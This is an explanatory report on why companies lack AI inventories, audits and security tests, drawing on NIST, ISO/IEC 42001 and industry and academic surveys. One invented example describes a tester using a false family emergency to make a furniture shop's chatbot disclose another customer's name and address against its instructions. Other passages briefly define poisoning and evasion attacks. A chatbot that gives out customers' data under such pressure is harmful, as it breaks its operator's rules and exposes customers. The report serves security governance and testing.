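# Why companies skip AI inventories, audits and model tests

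## What an AI inventory, an audit and a model test do

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, sort job applications, detect fraud and write software. Many cannot name every AI system they run, and have never checked some of those systems for errors or security weaknesses. The usual explanations are that they are under pressure to launch, testing is expensive, someone else bears the losses, and they don't know which systems they are running.

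Three practices are meant to prevent this. An AI inventory is an up-to-date list of an organisation's AI systems that records each one's owner, purpose, data, supplier and status. Model testing means running a system on chosen inputs, before launch and after changes, to find errors or security weaknesses. In an AI audit, people who did not build a system check whether it and its controls meet stated requirements. Those requirements may come from a law, a contract, a published standard or the company's governance policy, which is its written rules for approving, using and overseeing AI.

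### Why the list comes first

A security team plans its tests for the year from a list of systems, so a system that isn't on the list doesn't get scheduled for a test. In *Driving AI Transparency*, the Institute for Security and Technology calls identifying components and assets the starting point for most cybersecurity programmes.

Auditors face the same limit, since they normally draw their sample from the company's list. Suppose a company runs 60 AI systems, lists 40 and has tested all 40. An auditor who checks ten systems from the list, or all 40, will find that every one was tested. The audit result is 100%, but the true share may be as low as two thirds, because the 20 unlisted systems may be untested. An auditor could find the unlisted systems only by searching outside the list, through invoices, login records or network traffic.

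The inventory also depends on audits and model tests. A "last test" entry is useful only if somebody ran the test, and an audit may be the first time anyone outside the team compares the entry with the running system.

*Govern*, a chapter in an online playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI inventory as an organised database that may include system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of people to contact. With a usable inventory, staff can quickly find out when a model was last updated, or how many people all the company's models affect. NIST advises companies to make a specific person or team responsible for the inventory, and warns that a partial inventory may not provide the value of a full one. This problem is familiar in banking, where model inventories are much older.

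### One entry, field by field

The entry below describes a customer-service chatbot at Northmoor, an online furniture shop. The shop, the chatbot, the supplier and the model are all invented.

| Field | Entry | Later decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Name and status | Ask Northmoor; in use since 2 March 2026 | Whether the system belongs in this year's test schedule and audit sample |
| Owner | Head of customer service; technical contact in the web team | Who approves changes, and who can switch it off |
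| Purpose | Answering questions about orders, deliveries and returns | Whether a proposed new use needs a fresh review |
| Model and version | Marlow 4.1, since 12 October 2026 (before that, 4.0) | Whether the last test still covers what customers are using |
| Supplier | Talkwell Ltd, which rents the model from its developer | Whom to call about a flaw, and whether to renew the contract |
| Data | Names, addresses and order histories; chat logs for 90 days; no card numbers | Which privacy rules apply, and whom to notify after a leak |
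| Permissions | Reads all customers' orders, since 12 October 2026; issues refunds up to £40 | How much damage a failure could do, and so how deep the security test should go |
| Last test | Accuracy: 14 October 2026. Security: 16 February 2026 | Whether a new test is due |
| Retirement date | 28 February 2028, when the contract ends | When to close accounts, withdraw access and archive or delete the logs |

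A reader can tell from this entry alone that the chatbot's current version has not had a security test. The model and its permissions changed in October. The team repeated the accuracy test two days later, but the last security test was in February.

The permissions field is easy to leave out because it describes what the model is connected to, not the model itself. But a system's permissions may matter more than how advanced its model is. In a framework for its examiners, the US bank regulator OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Northmoor's chatbot can pay out money and read every customer's address, so by this reasoning it belongs near the top of the test schedule, even if its model is simple.

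The retirement date also matters, because a chatbot that customers no longer see may still have a working login to the order database, and someone has to remember to close it. NIST suggests that companies decide how long to keep records of retired systems, because a regulator or a security investigator may ask about them later. Retired systems may stay in the inventory beside the active ones.

To fill in the supplier's side of an inventory entry, a company can ask for an AI bill of materials, a structured record of the models, datasets, software and other components in an AI system and how they depend on each other. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of minimum contents for this record, divided into seven groups, to help companies trace known flaws to the systems that contain them.

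### How systems stay off the list

A company can build AI, buy it, receive it in software it already has, acquire it through its staff's habits, or set it up as agents. Systems a company builds itself should be the easiest to record, because a project usually has a budget and a manager, but prototypes are an exception. For example, an analyst writes a script that ranks complaints by urgency, and colleagues come to rely on it. Because the script was never launched, nobody ever had to fill in the form for new systems. NHIMG, a trade site on digital identity, warns that inventories fail when teams rely on self-reporting alone, partly because of hidden prototypes. This is practitioners' advice, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible.

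A purchase at least leaves an invoice, but the invoice lists a supplier and a service. A line such as "candidate screening, annual licence" doesn't show that a model ranks the applicants. A department may also pay by card for something too cheap to need the purchasing office's approval. In either case, the company's records show that it bought software but not that the software uses AI.

AI that arrives in a software update doesn't even leave an invoice. Suppose Northmoor approved its email package in 2021, and in 2026 the supplier adds an assistant that can read every mailbox. Northmoor hasn't bought anything, so there is no purchase review, and its software register still shows the same product. According to NHIMG, controls tend to break down where AI is built into online software or developers' workflows that the security team cannot list by itself. The consultancy RockCyber wrote its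 *AI Governance Playbook* for companies that make daily use of AI they did not build and cannot fully see. RockCyber has an interest in describing the problem as common.

Staff also use shadow AI, which is AI that the organisation has not approved or does not know about. For example, a sales manager might paste a draft contract into a free chatbot through a personal account, which leaves no invoice or company login. A ban may make this use harder to find because it gives staff a reason not to mention it.

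Agents also make it harder to decide what an inventory should count. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as sending messages or changing records. If a product lets employees create agents by describing a task, the inventory may list only the product while thirty agents run inside it, each with its own permissions. If an agent changes an invoice using its creator's login, the activity log shows the change as that employee's. The agent may also keep running without an owner after the employee leaves the company.

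It is unsettled whether thirty agents need thirty entries. NHIMG notes that no universal standard exists for how detailed an inventory must be, and advises companies to start with systems that have access to sensitive data, act on live systems or feed regulated decisions. NIST prefers an inventory of every system but accepts the high-risk ones as a minimum. The shorter list takes less work to maintain, but the company must still find all its systems first, because it can't rate the risk of an assistant it doesn't know about.

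### What each check can and cannot find

An accuracy test compares a system's outputs with known right answers. Northmoor's team might collect 400 customer questions, agree on the correct replies and count how many the chatbot gets right. This would catch a chatbot that promises 60 days for returns when the shop allows 30. The result applies to questions like those in the test, asked by people who want an honest answer. NIST says in its announcement of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide to building such tests, that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly between fields. A good score on furniture deliveries is therefore weak evidence about medical advice, for example. A high score also doesn't establish that a system is safe to use. NIST notes at the start of *Map*, another chapter of the playbook, that highly accurate systems can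 cause harm.

In a security test, the testers act as attackers would. NIST's suggestions, reproduced on the site myctrl.tools, include red-team exercises, in which people working for a system's owner attack it, and measurements such as how long it takes to get past a safeguard. The attacks testers should try are still changing, particularly for agents. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to counter them, open for comment until 18 December.

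An auditor works mostly from evidence about the system, such as the inventory entry, test reports, approvals and written policy. The auditor can use these to establish that the security test is out of date, that the named owner left in June, or that the person who signed off the test also ran the project. Developers and testers never checked for these problems. But this kind of audit doesn't involve attacking the chatbot or counting its wrong answers unless the auditor commissions a new test.

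A fault in the invented chatbot, Ask Northmoor, shows the difference. Until October, it could open only the logged-in customer's orders. The new version can open any order, and the web team has instructed it to discuss only the customer's own purchases. A tester logs in as one customer, types another customer's order number and says the order is her husband's, and that he is in hospital and needs to know where the sofa is going. The chatbot gives her the other customer's name and address.

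The accuracy test missed this because all 400 questions came from customers asking about their own orders, and the replies were correct. An auditor would find a written privacy rule, a named owner and an overdue security test. The overdue test might lead to the discovery, but the auditor would still not know that the chatbot gives out addresses. The cause is a missing access control, a software-enforced rule on who or what may use a system or its data. A chatbot usually follows its instructions but not always, so the repair belongs in the order database, which should block access to the record whatever the chatbot requests.

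Security testers would probably not notice a wrong returns period, and a clean report from them means only that the attacks they tried did not work.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Two documents dominate advice on how to organise all this, and neither is law. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released in January 2023 and is now revising, is for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that lists the desired outcomes, covers all three practices:

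- On inventories, it asks for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities.
- On testing, it states that organisations should test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation. They should show that a system is valid and reliable, and separately evaluate and document its security.
- On audits it is looser. It asks that independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, take part in regular assessments.

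The core text sets no interval for "regularly" and no pass mark. The playbook adds practical suggestions, among them that the managers of development should not also manage testing, but NIST tells readers to borrow as many or as few of these as they like. (Readers who look for the framework may meet a new vocabulary. US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of autumn 2026, and NIST's topic page now has the title *Super intelligence*, though it lists the framework under its old name.)

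The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, roughly the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI, and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A company can be certified against it, which is not possible with NIST's framework. To be certified, a company must carry out risk assessments and internal audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* quotes a clause that also requires the company to compare its controls with a reference list in the standard's Annex A and verify that it has omitted no necessary control. Outside auditors then assess the company in two stages. At NSAI, the Irish standards authority, they first review the documents, then evaluate whether the system works in practice and conforms to the standard.

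A NIST table matching its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 gives an idea of where the standard is specific. Independent assessment corresponds to the internal audit programme, and proof that a system is valid and reliable corresponds, among other things, to an entry on verification and validation. The nearest equivalents to the inventory are entries on documenting resources, such as data, tools and computing. Security evaluation has no counterpart as obvious, since NIST matches it to seven entries on subjects from data to staff roles, but not to the one on verification and validation.

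A certificate is therefore limited evidence about any single system. The vendor guide *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors* explains that the internal audit assesses whether the management system operates as required, not whether an individual model meets a performance benchmark. Northmoor could hold a certificate while its chatbot gave out addresses, at least until the next security test.

The standard is voluntary, but customers can make it harder to avoid by asking for it in their contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* attributes part of the growing demand for certification to this supply-chain pressure, and cites new AI provisions in Microsoft's supplier programme.

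## How many companies skip these practices, 2019 to 2026

The evidence on how many companies keep inventories, run audits and test their AI comes mainly from surveys by organisations that sell consulting, audits or training. Deloitte questioned 2,737 executives in nine countries between October and December 2019 for one of the more detailed surveys, *Thriving in the era of pervasive AI*. All the companies surveyed already used AI. Two in five respondents were in the United States, and 70% held top posts, such as chief executive or chief technology officer.

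Deloitte sorted the companies by how many AI systems they had in live use and how highly respondents rated their company's expertise. It classed 27% as starters, 47% as skilled and 26% as seasoned adopters, and reported what each group was doing to manage AI risks.

| Practice | Starters | Skilled | Seasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inventory of all AI implementations | 32% | 35% | 35% |
| Internal audit and testing | 39% | 38% | 43% |
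| Independent audit and testing by outside vendors | 32% | 37% | 36% |

Weighted by group size, about 34% of the executives reported a formal inventory, 40% reported internal audit and testing, and 35% reported outside audits. Roughly two thirds therefore did not report a formal inventory. Deloitte did not publish the exact question, and it combined internal auditing and testing in one answer, so a company that audited its paperwork but never tested a system by attacking it could have said yes.

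### Why experience hardly mattered

Being new to AI does not seem to be the only reason companies skip these practices. Seasoned adopters were only three or four percentage points more likely than starters to follow each one, and with groups of about 700 people, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points.

Seasoned adopters were hardly more likely than starters to keep an AI inventory, but they were more likely to do other kinds of risk work. Among seasoned adopters, 43% worked with outside parties on AI ethics and 43% had made AI part of their wider risk management, compared with 31% and 32% of starters.

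The flat rate is worrying because seasoned adopters have more AI systems to list. A company with three systems may manage without a formal inventory if one person can remember them all, but this doesn't work for a company with hundreds. Deloitte mentions a bank that counted 20,000 models that used advanced or AI-powered algorithms.

These companies may be doing better than the result suggests. The survey option was an inventory of *all* AI implementations, and an executive with hundreds of systems may hesitate to choose it even if the company has a decent partial list. The survey also compared different companies at one time, rather than following the same companies as they gained experience.

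Jeff Loucks, who directed one of the two Deloitte centres behind the survey, said in TechCentral.ie's *Securing AI and ML projects* (August 2020) that companies "aren't doing a great job right now of implementing" basic security practices such as full inventories, audits and tests. He added that companies worried more about cybersecurity as they gained experience with AI, which makes it hard to blame the missing inventories on ignorance of the risk.

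Deloitte later analyzed the same answers for a wider range of concerns and found that these were strongest at companies of medium maturity. It suggested that beginners don't yet see the risks and that advanced companies have learned to handle them. That may be true of some risks. But if advanced companies worried less because they had better controls, we would expect more of them to have inventories and tests, and the table shows little sign of that.

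However, 56% of the executives surveyed agreed that their organisation was slowing its adoption of AI because of emerging risks, so these companies were not simply ignoring danger. That figure may overstate how many had already slowed down, because Deloitte's later analysis described the same 56% as companies that were slowing down or planned to. Meanwhile, 71% of respondents expected to spend more on AI in the following year.

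If 56% of companies were slowing down and about 34% had an inventory, then at least 22% must have reported slowing down without reporting an inventory. That minimum assumes every company with an inventory was also slowing down. Waiting may have been easier than making an inventory, since a company can postpone a project without hiring anyone to list or test what it already runs.

### What the 2026 surveys asked instead

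By 2026, the surveys mostly covered other questions. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security, governance and privacy, asked whether organisations could stop an AI system during a security incident. More than 3,400 people in these professions answered. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, including one in AI auditing, so it benefits if employers conclude that their staff need training.

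In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. The announcement paraphrases the question. The full results followed in May. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA reported in a commentary on the poll that only 12% had a documented process and tested it regularly.

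ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) covers the 681 European respondents, who answered in February. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system and 21% said within half an hour. ISACA took this to suggest that in most organisations a compromised system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. But no more than 20% of respondents can have given a longer time, and the true time is unknown for the 59%. ISACA blurred the difference between not knowing how quickly a system could be halted and being unable to halt it quickly. A privacy officer, for example, may have no idea how to stop a chatbot that the web team could switch off in two minutes.

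It still matters that they didn't know, because auditors and security staff are among the people a company would turn to in an incident. An inventory entry like the one for Northmoor's chatbot would show them who can switch the system off. The poll is therefore indirect evidence that many organisations have no inventory, or none that these staff use. The published results contain no question about inventories, so they can't be used to count those organisations.

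In ISACA's survey, 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, 30% had a limited one and 25% had none. A company can write a policy without listing any of its AI systems, so these figures don't measure how many companies have their AI under control. ISACA similarly argues in its commentary that a policy may describe acceptable use, but that handling an incident requires someone with the authority to stop the system, a fallback and a procedure that staff have practised. The gap between the 38% with a formal policy and the 12% with a tested shutdown process fits this argument.

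Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all at director level or above and from organisations with AI in daily use. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous AI agents. Deloitte did not publish the question, but it has described a mature model as one with clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. A company that had listed all its agents but did not monitor them in real time might therefore reasonably have answered no. And since only 23% of the organisations were making even moderate use of agents, many of those without a mature model may have had few agents to govern.

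The same survey included a question on risk and governance whose wording is public. It asked leaders to rate their organisation's preparedness "with respect to broadly adopting AI tools/applications", and 30% chose "highly prepared". This measures leaders' confidence about adopting AI widely, not whether their organisations have a list of the AI systems they already run.

The closest thing to direct evidence on inventories in this report comes from one of its 15 interviews. An AI leader discovered that the organisation had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models, because teams had developed them without systematic tracking. One interview can't show how common this is, but it does confirm that this can happen in a large organisation with somebody in charge of AI.

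Deloitte's second survey of the year, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), covered only agents. Between April and June, it surveyed 501 leaders at US companies that were at least piloting them. Of these leaders, 39% called their organisation prepared or highly prepared on risk, security and governance. When asked what stood in the way of running the business with agents, 70% said they did not feel they could trust and govern them. Deloitte sells advice on this kind of change, and its announcement recommends much of it. But the leaders had little obvious reason to make their own companies look unready, so Deloitte's sales interest is more likely to have affected its choice of questions than their answers.

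### How much AI use companies can see

Some surveys cover visibility, meaning how much of its own AI use a company knows about. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 25% reported "loss of visibility, control or agent permissions". Pogorelec does not name a sponsor, but quotes the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy, on the results.

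This answer combines three problems. A company may know exactly which agents it runs but have lost track of what they are allowed to do, so its list of agents is complete but the permissions recorded there are wrong. The 25% therefore doesn't measure the share of fast-moving companies that have lost sight of their AI, which could be much lower, or higher if some companies haven't noticed.

That last possibility affects every survey of this kind. Vanson Bourne also found that 31% reported unapproved AI tools in use, but respondents can report only the tools they have heard about. A manager who is unaware of any may work at a company that has none, or at one where people hide them well. When asked about uses the employer might not know of, one respondent, a mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company, admitted to uploading business and company information to an AI app while understanding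 the security implications. That manager's boss, if surveyed instead, might truthfully have reported no unapproved tools.

In its poll, ISACA asked whether employees must disclose that they used AI to create or substantially assist with their work. Only 18% of respondents said their organisation required this and enforced it. Another 20% said it was required but enforced inconsistently, and 32% said there was no such requirement. Yet 90% believed employees were using AI. Many organisations evidently assume that AI is in use but have no routine way to learn where, though a company without disclosure rules may have other ways to find out.

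### Whether the figures show a trend

About 34% of companies had an inventory in 2019, 21% had mature governance of agents in 2025, and 12% had a tested shutdown process in 2026. These figures measure different practices, so they don't show a decline over time. Nor do Deloitte's two reports of 2026 show an improvement in preparedness on risk and governance, because their figures of 30% and 39% aren't comparable. The 30% counts only the "highly prepared" in 24 countries. The 39% also includes the "prepared" and comes from US companies working with agents.

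Measuring a trend requires asking similar people the same question at different times, and a few pairs of surveys come close to this. In May and June 2024, Deloitte asked 2,770 leaders in 14 countries what their organisations were doing to manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Several of the answer options were almost the same as those offered in 2019. In 2024, 43% of leaders reported internal audits and testing, and 37% or less reported a formal inventory. Deloitte has also repeated a question about preparedness, starting with a survey of 2,835 leaders in late 2023 that Compliance Week's *Deloitte survey* covered, and ISACA has repeated its question about policy.

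| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inventory (Deloitte) | About 34%, late 2019 | 37% or less, mid-2024 | All AI, then generative AI only; different mix of countries |
| Internal audit and testing (Deloitte) | About 40%, late 2019 | 43%, mid-2024 | As above |
| Highly prepared on risk and governance (Deloitte) | 25%, late 2023 | 30%, August–September 2025 | Generative AI, then AI in general; more countries |
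| Formal, comprehensive AI policy (ISACA) | 28%, 2025 | 38%, 2026 | No reported change in the question |

The figures for inventories and for internal audit and testing show no clear change in almost five years, but this is weak evidence that practices stayed the same. Generative AI was new to most companies in 2024, so a company might have had an inventory of its older models but not of its chatbots. It would have counted as having an inventory in 2019 and lacking one in 2024, even though it hadn't dropped anything. The 2019 sample also included 300 respondents in China, while the 2024 sample included none in China and 200 in India.

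In Deloitte's surveys, the share of highly prepared organisations fell from 25% in late 2023 to 23% in mid-2024. It later rose, but most of the increase came in the latest survey, when the question no longer mentioned generative AI specifically. Leaders may have become better prepared, or they may feel more confident about AI in general than about generative AI.

The rise in formal policies has the best support. ISACA polled the same kinds of professionals a year apart, and ten points is a large change. ISACA's *The AI Reality* gives a margin of error of two points for its 2024 poll, which had 3,270 responses. That margin covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that people whose employers take AI seriously are more willing to answer a poll about it. But that bias was presumably present in both years, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

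ISACA's chief strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, said with the European results that the gap between deployment and governance "is not closing; it is growing", but the poll doesn't establish this. ISACA would need to measure both deployment and governance at least twice and find that deployment had grown faster. The published results contain only one clear comparison of governance over time, the share of companies with a formal policy, and that share rose. Dimitriadis may still be right, since companies can add systems faster than they write policies.

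The levels are also less certain than they look, because respondents report on their own organisations and nobody checks the answers. An executive responsible for AI has a reason to claim an inventory that exists mostly in name. The company from the earlier example, which had listed 40 of its 60 systems, could honestly say that it keeps one. Surveys can also undercount, since a chief executive may not know about a list that the security team maintains, and some companies that don't claim a "formal" inventory will have a usable spreadsheet. Overcounting seems likely to outweigh undercounting, because a list can be incomplete in ways its owner can't notice. If so, fewer than a third of AI-using companies had a complete inventory in 2019, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

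The samples also don't represent companies in general. Just over half of Deloitte's respondents in 2019 worked for organisations that had spent more than $20 million on AI in the previous year, and Vanson Bourne left out every company with revenue below $500 million. IBM's breach studies, which also contain figures on AI governance, cover only organisations that have suffered a breach. Small companies like Northmoor hardly appear in any of these samples. Size may well matter. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90% of companies with revenue up to $5 billion wanted a better approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI, against 70% of larger ones. It isn't known whether the pattern continues down to companies with 50 employees.

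In late 2019, most executives at AI-using companies did not report a formal inventory or internal audits and tests, and experience with AI made little difference. In 2026, most of the audit and security professionals in ISACA's poll could not say how fast their organisation could stop an AI system, and few knew of a regularly tested shutdown process. The 2026 evidence supports only a looser claim about neglect, and the evidence from the two years does not show whether neglect has grown or shrunk.

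None of these surveys measures how many companies have tested their AI systems for security weaknesses. Deloitte came closest in 2019 and 2024, but it grouped audits with tests of every kind. It would be useful to ask companies how many of their AI systems have had a security test since their last major change. But companies would need an inventory with test dates to answer, so many of the companies of most interest could not reply.

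## What engineers, security staff and executives say about why AI goes untested

Surveys of executives can show how many companies lack AI inventories and tests, but rarely why. Since 2020, researchers have looked for reasons by questioning the engineers who build AI systems and the security staff who protect them. Most of these studies are small, and most are about machine learning, software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Four causes come up repeatedly: nobody is responsible for the task, engineers and security staff each lack half the necessary training, usable tools are missing, and few people have seen an attack.

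The studies mainly cover attacks on the model itself. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data a model learns from. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to make a trained model give a wrong answer, as when a spammer misspells words to get past a filter. Attackers may also copy a model by sending it many queries, or use its answers to work out whose data it learned from. The missing access control at Northmoor, which let the chatbot open any customer's order, is a more ordinary flaw. A company could ignore attacks on its models but still test its access controls, and these studies don't show how many do.

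### Four studies, 2020 to 2026

In the earliest of the four studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft team interviewed the developer in charge of models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, so this group should have been better prepared than most.

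*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 83 people who worked with machine learning, mostly in Europe, conducted between July and October 2020. Of the respondents, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks described in the survey. The 65% who said it was important or very important to secure their models scored no higher than the rest on awareness of attacks and defences. The respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew the survey was about security and privacy, so engineers in general may well have known less.

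This survey also comes closest to measuring how many people test their models. Depending on the attack, 10–20% of respondents had practical experience of it, but the paper is unclear about what kind. Boenisch and colleagues say in one place that these respondents had carried out the attack, for instance to test a defence, and in another that they had put a defence in place.

In the largest of the four studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone circumvent an AI system. Twenty-four said they had, but only five described something that could be an attack on a model. Grosse and colleagues also counted how many of seven safeguards each organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced a circumvention,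 expected an attack or had used machine learning for longer.

The effect of experience seems to conflict with Deloitte's 2019 survey, in which experienced companies were hardly more likely to keep inventories or run audits. But Grosse and colleagues counted a broader set of precautions, and the experienced companies in Deloitte's survey did more of some other kinds of risk work.

These three studies are dated, because their respondents answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when companies mostly used machine learning for jobs such as forecasting sales or classifying images. For a newer study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and separately gave 15 students two hacking exercises. The paper came out in February 2026, but they recruited some of the professionals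 at a conference in March 2023, so the answers may be much older than the paper.

Five of the 12 professionals had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. Kakkad and colleagues' statistics don't support their main conclusion that professionals with a security background, or an education in privacy, were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no difference. They used Fisher's exact test, which should add up the probabilities of the observed result and every other result at least as unlikely, assuming that background and concern are unrelated. They calculated only the probability of the observed result, which makes a chance pattern look significant.

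The test, done correctly on the counts in their appendix, gives p-values of about 0.80 for security experience, 0.07 for security education and 0.73 for privacy education, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. There was also little difference in concern to explain, since 11 of the 12 called security extremely or moderately relevant to machine learning.

The 2026 study therefore confirms very little of the earlier findings and overturns none of them. Several of the professionals did suggest that companies train their machine-learning engineers in security or hire security experts, which fits those findings.

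### Nobody owns the task

The best evidence on ownership comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which used 21 long interviews with data scientists and engineers to learn why companies don't defend their models. The researchers avoided mentioning security when recruiting so that they wouldn't attract only people interested in it. Only one participant tested models for attacks before release, and none monitored running models for them.

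When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting the models, one participant answered, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security". Others named the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. If each group assumes another is handling security, nobody schedules a test or notices the lack of one. But Mink and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing site, and freelancers may know less than permanent staff about who does what.

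Splitting the work between teams makes this worse. In a poisoning attack, the false data comes in through the team that collects data, but the errors appear later, when another team has trained the model and customers are using it. Some of the data scientists didn't know what checks the data team had made, and one data engineer knew little about what the models were for. A tester would need to know both. A manager who worked on models for banking said of the company's security team, "We have never worked on a project together", but still counted on that team as the first line of defence. That confidence may be misplaced, because a client with permission to query a model can sometimes extract private data without breaking into anything.

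A lack of ownership only partly explains why AI goes untested. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, most respondents said that they, their colleagues or a specialist looked after the security of their models. A minority said nobody did, though these respondents came from companies of every size. A model with an owner may still go untested. Several respondents said the job belonged to their IT department, and some said it fell to whoever put the model into use, who may have had neither the time nor the training for it.

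Companies may also leave testing to their suppliers. Ten of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". A respondent to the later survey hoped that the default security of Google's and Amazon's services would be enough. A supplier can test its own model but not everything a customer connects to it. The developer of Northmoor's model, for example, can't know which orders the shop's database will let the chatbot open.

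Appointing testers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers, and found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made the testing less effective. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of this work. The study was more about harm to users than security, but new security testers could meet the same resistance.

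### Engineers and security staff each have half the training

Testing a model's resistance to attacks requires knowledge of both machine learning and security. Among the 139 practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 35% about security and 29% about attacks on machine learning. Only 17% claimed all three. Respondents rated their own knowledge. They came mainly from machine-learning communities, so the survey is weaker evidence of what security staff know.

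Engineers had few chances to learn about attacks on models. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, only 30% of respondents had learned about machine learning security and privacy at university, and most relied on practice and self-study. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, almost half the participants had not known about attacks on models. Their employers' security courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing, and none of the participants had come across attacks on models in an online course.

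A team that only partly understands an attack can dismiss a real danger. One engineer had heard of evasion attacks but believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers. But the company offered its models to customers through an online interface, and an attacker can often find inputs that fool a model just by querying it.

Another participant described a team that tested its models by inviting colleagues to type in anything they liked: "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". This may reveal that a model fails on negative numbers or very long sentences, but it is unlikely to find an attack that none of the colleagues has heard of.

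Security staff had the opposite gap in knowledge. Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits could already withstand attacks, because they expected large companies such as Google and Facebook to have tested them. The 2026 hacking exercises give a small example of the same gap. Ten of the 15 students specialised in information security. Twelve of the 15 solved the first exercise, which was to train a simple model, but none solved the second, which was to poison the data of a shop's chatbot. Almost half said the 15 minutes they had for the second exercise were too short, so the result doesn't mean they couldn't have learned to do it.

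More training would probably help. Grosse and colleagues found that respondents who knew about attacks on models reported more safeguards at their organisations. But the safeguards could have come first, since a company with many of them may also teach its staff about attacks.

People who know which precautions to take don't always take them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is a study of 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation. They widely recommended safeguards for the language models they used at work, such as running the models on the organisation's own computers, but had rarely put these safeguards in place. Many were still keen to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure.

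The executives who approve budgets and staff may know even less. EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It asked them to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY's announcement is unclear about whether 12% matched all five risks or 12% was the average across the five, but either way, no more than 12% can have got all five right.

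EY, which sells advice on AI risk, decided which answers were correct, and its announcement doesn't include the questions. Someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 12% suggests that the questions had many options, or that executives and EY disagreed about what a suitable control is.

The same executives reported that their organisations had adopted an average of seven out of ten measures for responsible AI. An executive who can't match a control to a risk may not reliably know whether the company has that control, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which executives describe their own companies.

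Knowledge also matters further down the organisation, because more employees now build AI systems. Two thirds of the companies in EY's survey let employees develop or deploy their own agents in some form, but only 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies on this. A salesperson who sets up an agent may be its only developer and tester, with no training in either job.

### The tools exist, but engineers rarely use them

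Twenty-two organisations told Kumar and colleagues that they lacked the right tools, although free software for simulating attacks on models was already available. Their paper names three such toolkits. The organisations had this difficulty partly because engineers didn't know about the software. Boenisch and colleagues asked about eight software libraries for security and privacy in machine learning. Very few respondents had used any of them, and only one library was familiar to about half.

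The tools also didn't fit into engineers' daily work. Many companies test ordinary software automatically each time a developer changes it, and Kumar and colleagues wanted models tested against attacks in the same way. Three years later, none of the participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues knew of a ready-made defence. Several said they would look for one in the software they already used, such as Google's cloud service. The alternative was to work from research papers, which some found hard to understand and harder to turn into working software.

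Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant, who worked on economic forecasts, said a bank would not accept this because lower accuracy would cost it money. In the 2026 survey, about two thirds of the professionals thought security measures would affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. This concern about accuracy may also weaken the case for testing, since a team gains little from finding a flaw it would refuse to fix.

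Most of this evidence is at least three years old, and tools may have improved since. But even the guidance for agents is unfinished. NIST's catalogue of attacks on agents was still a draft in November 2026.

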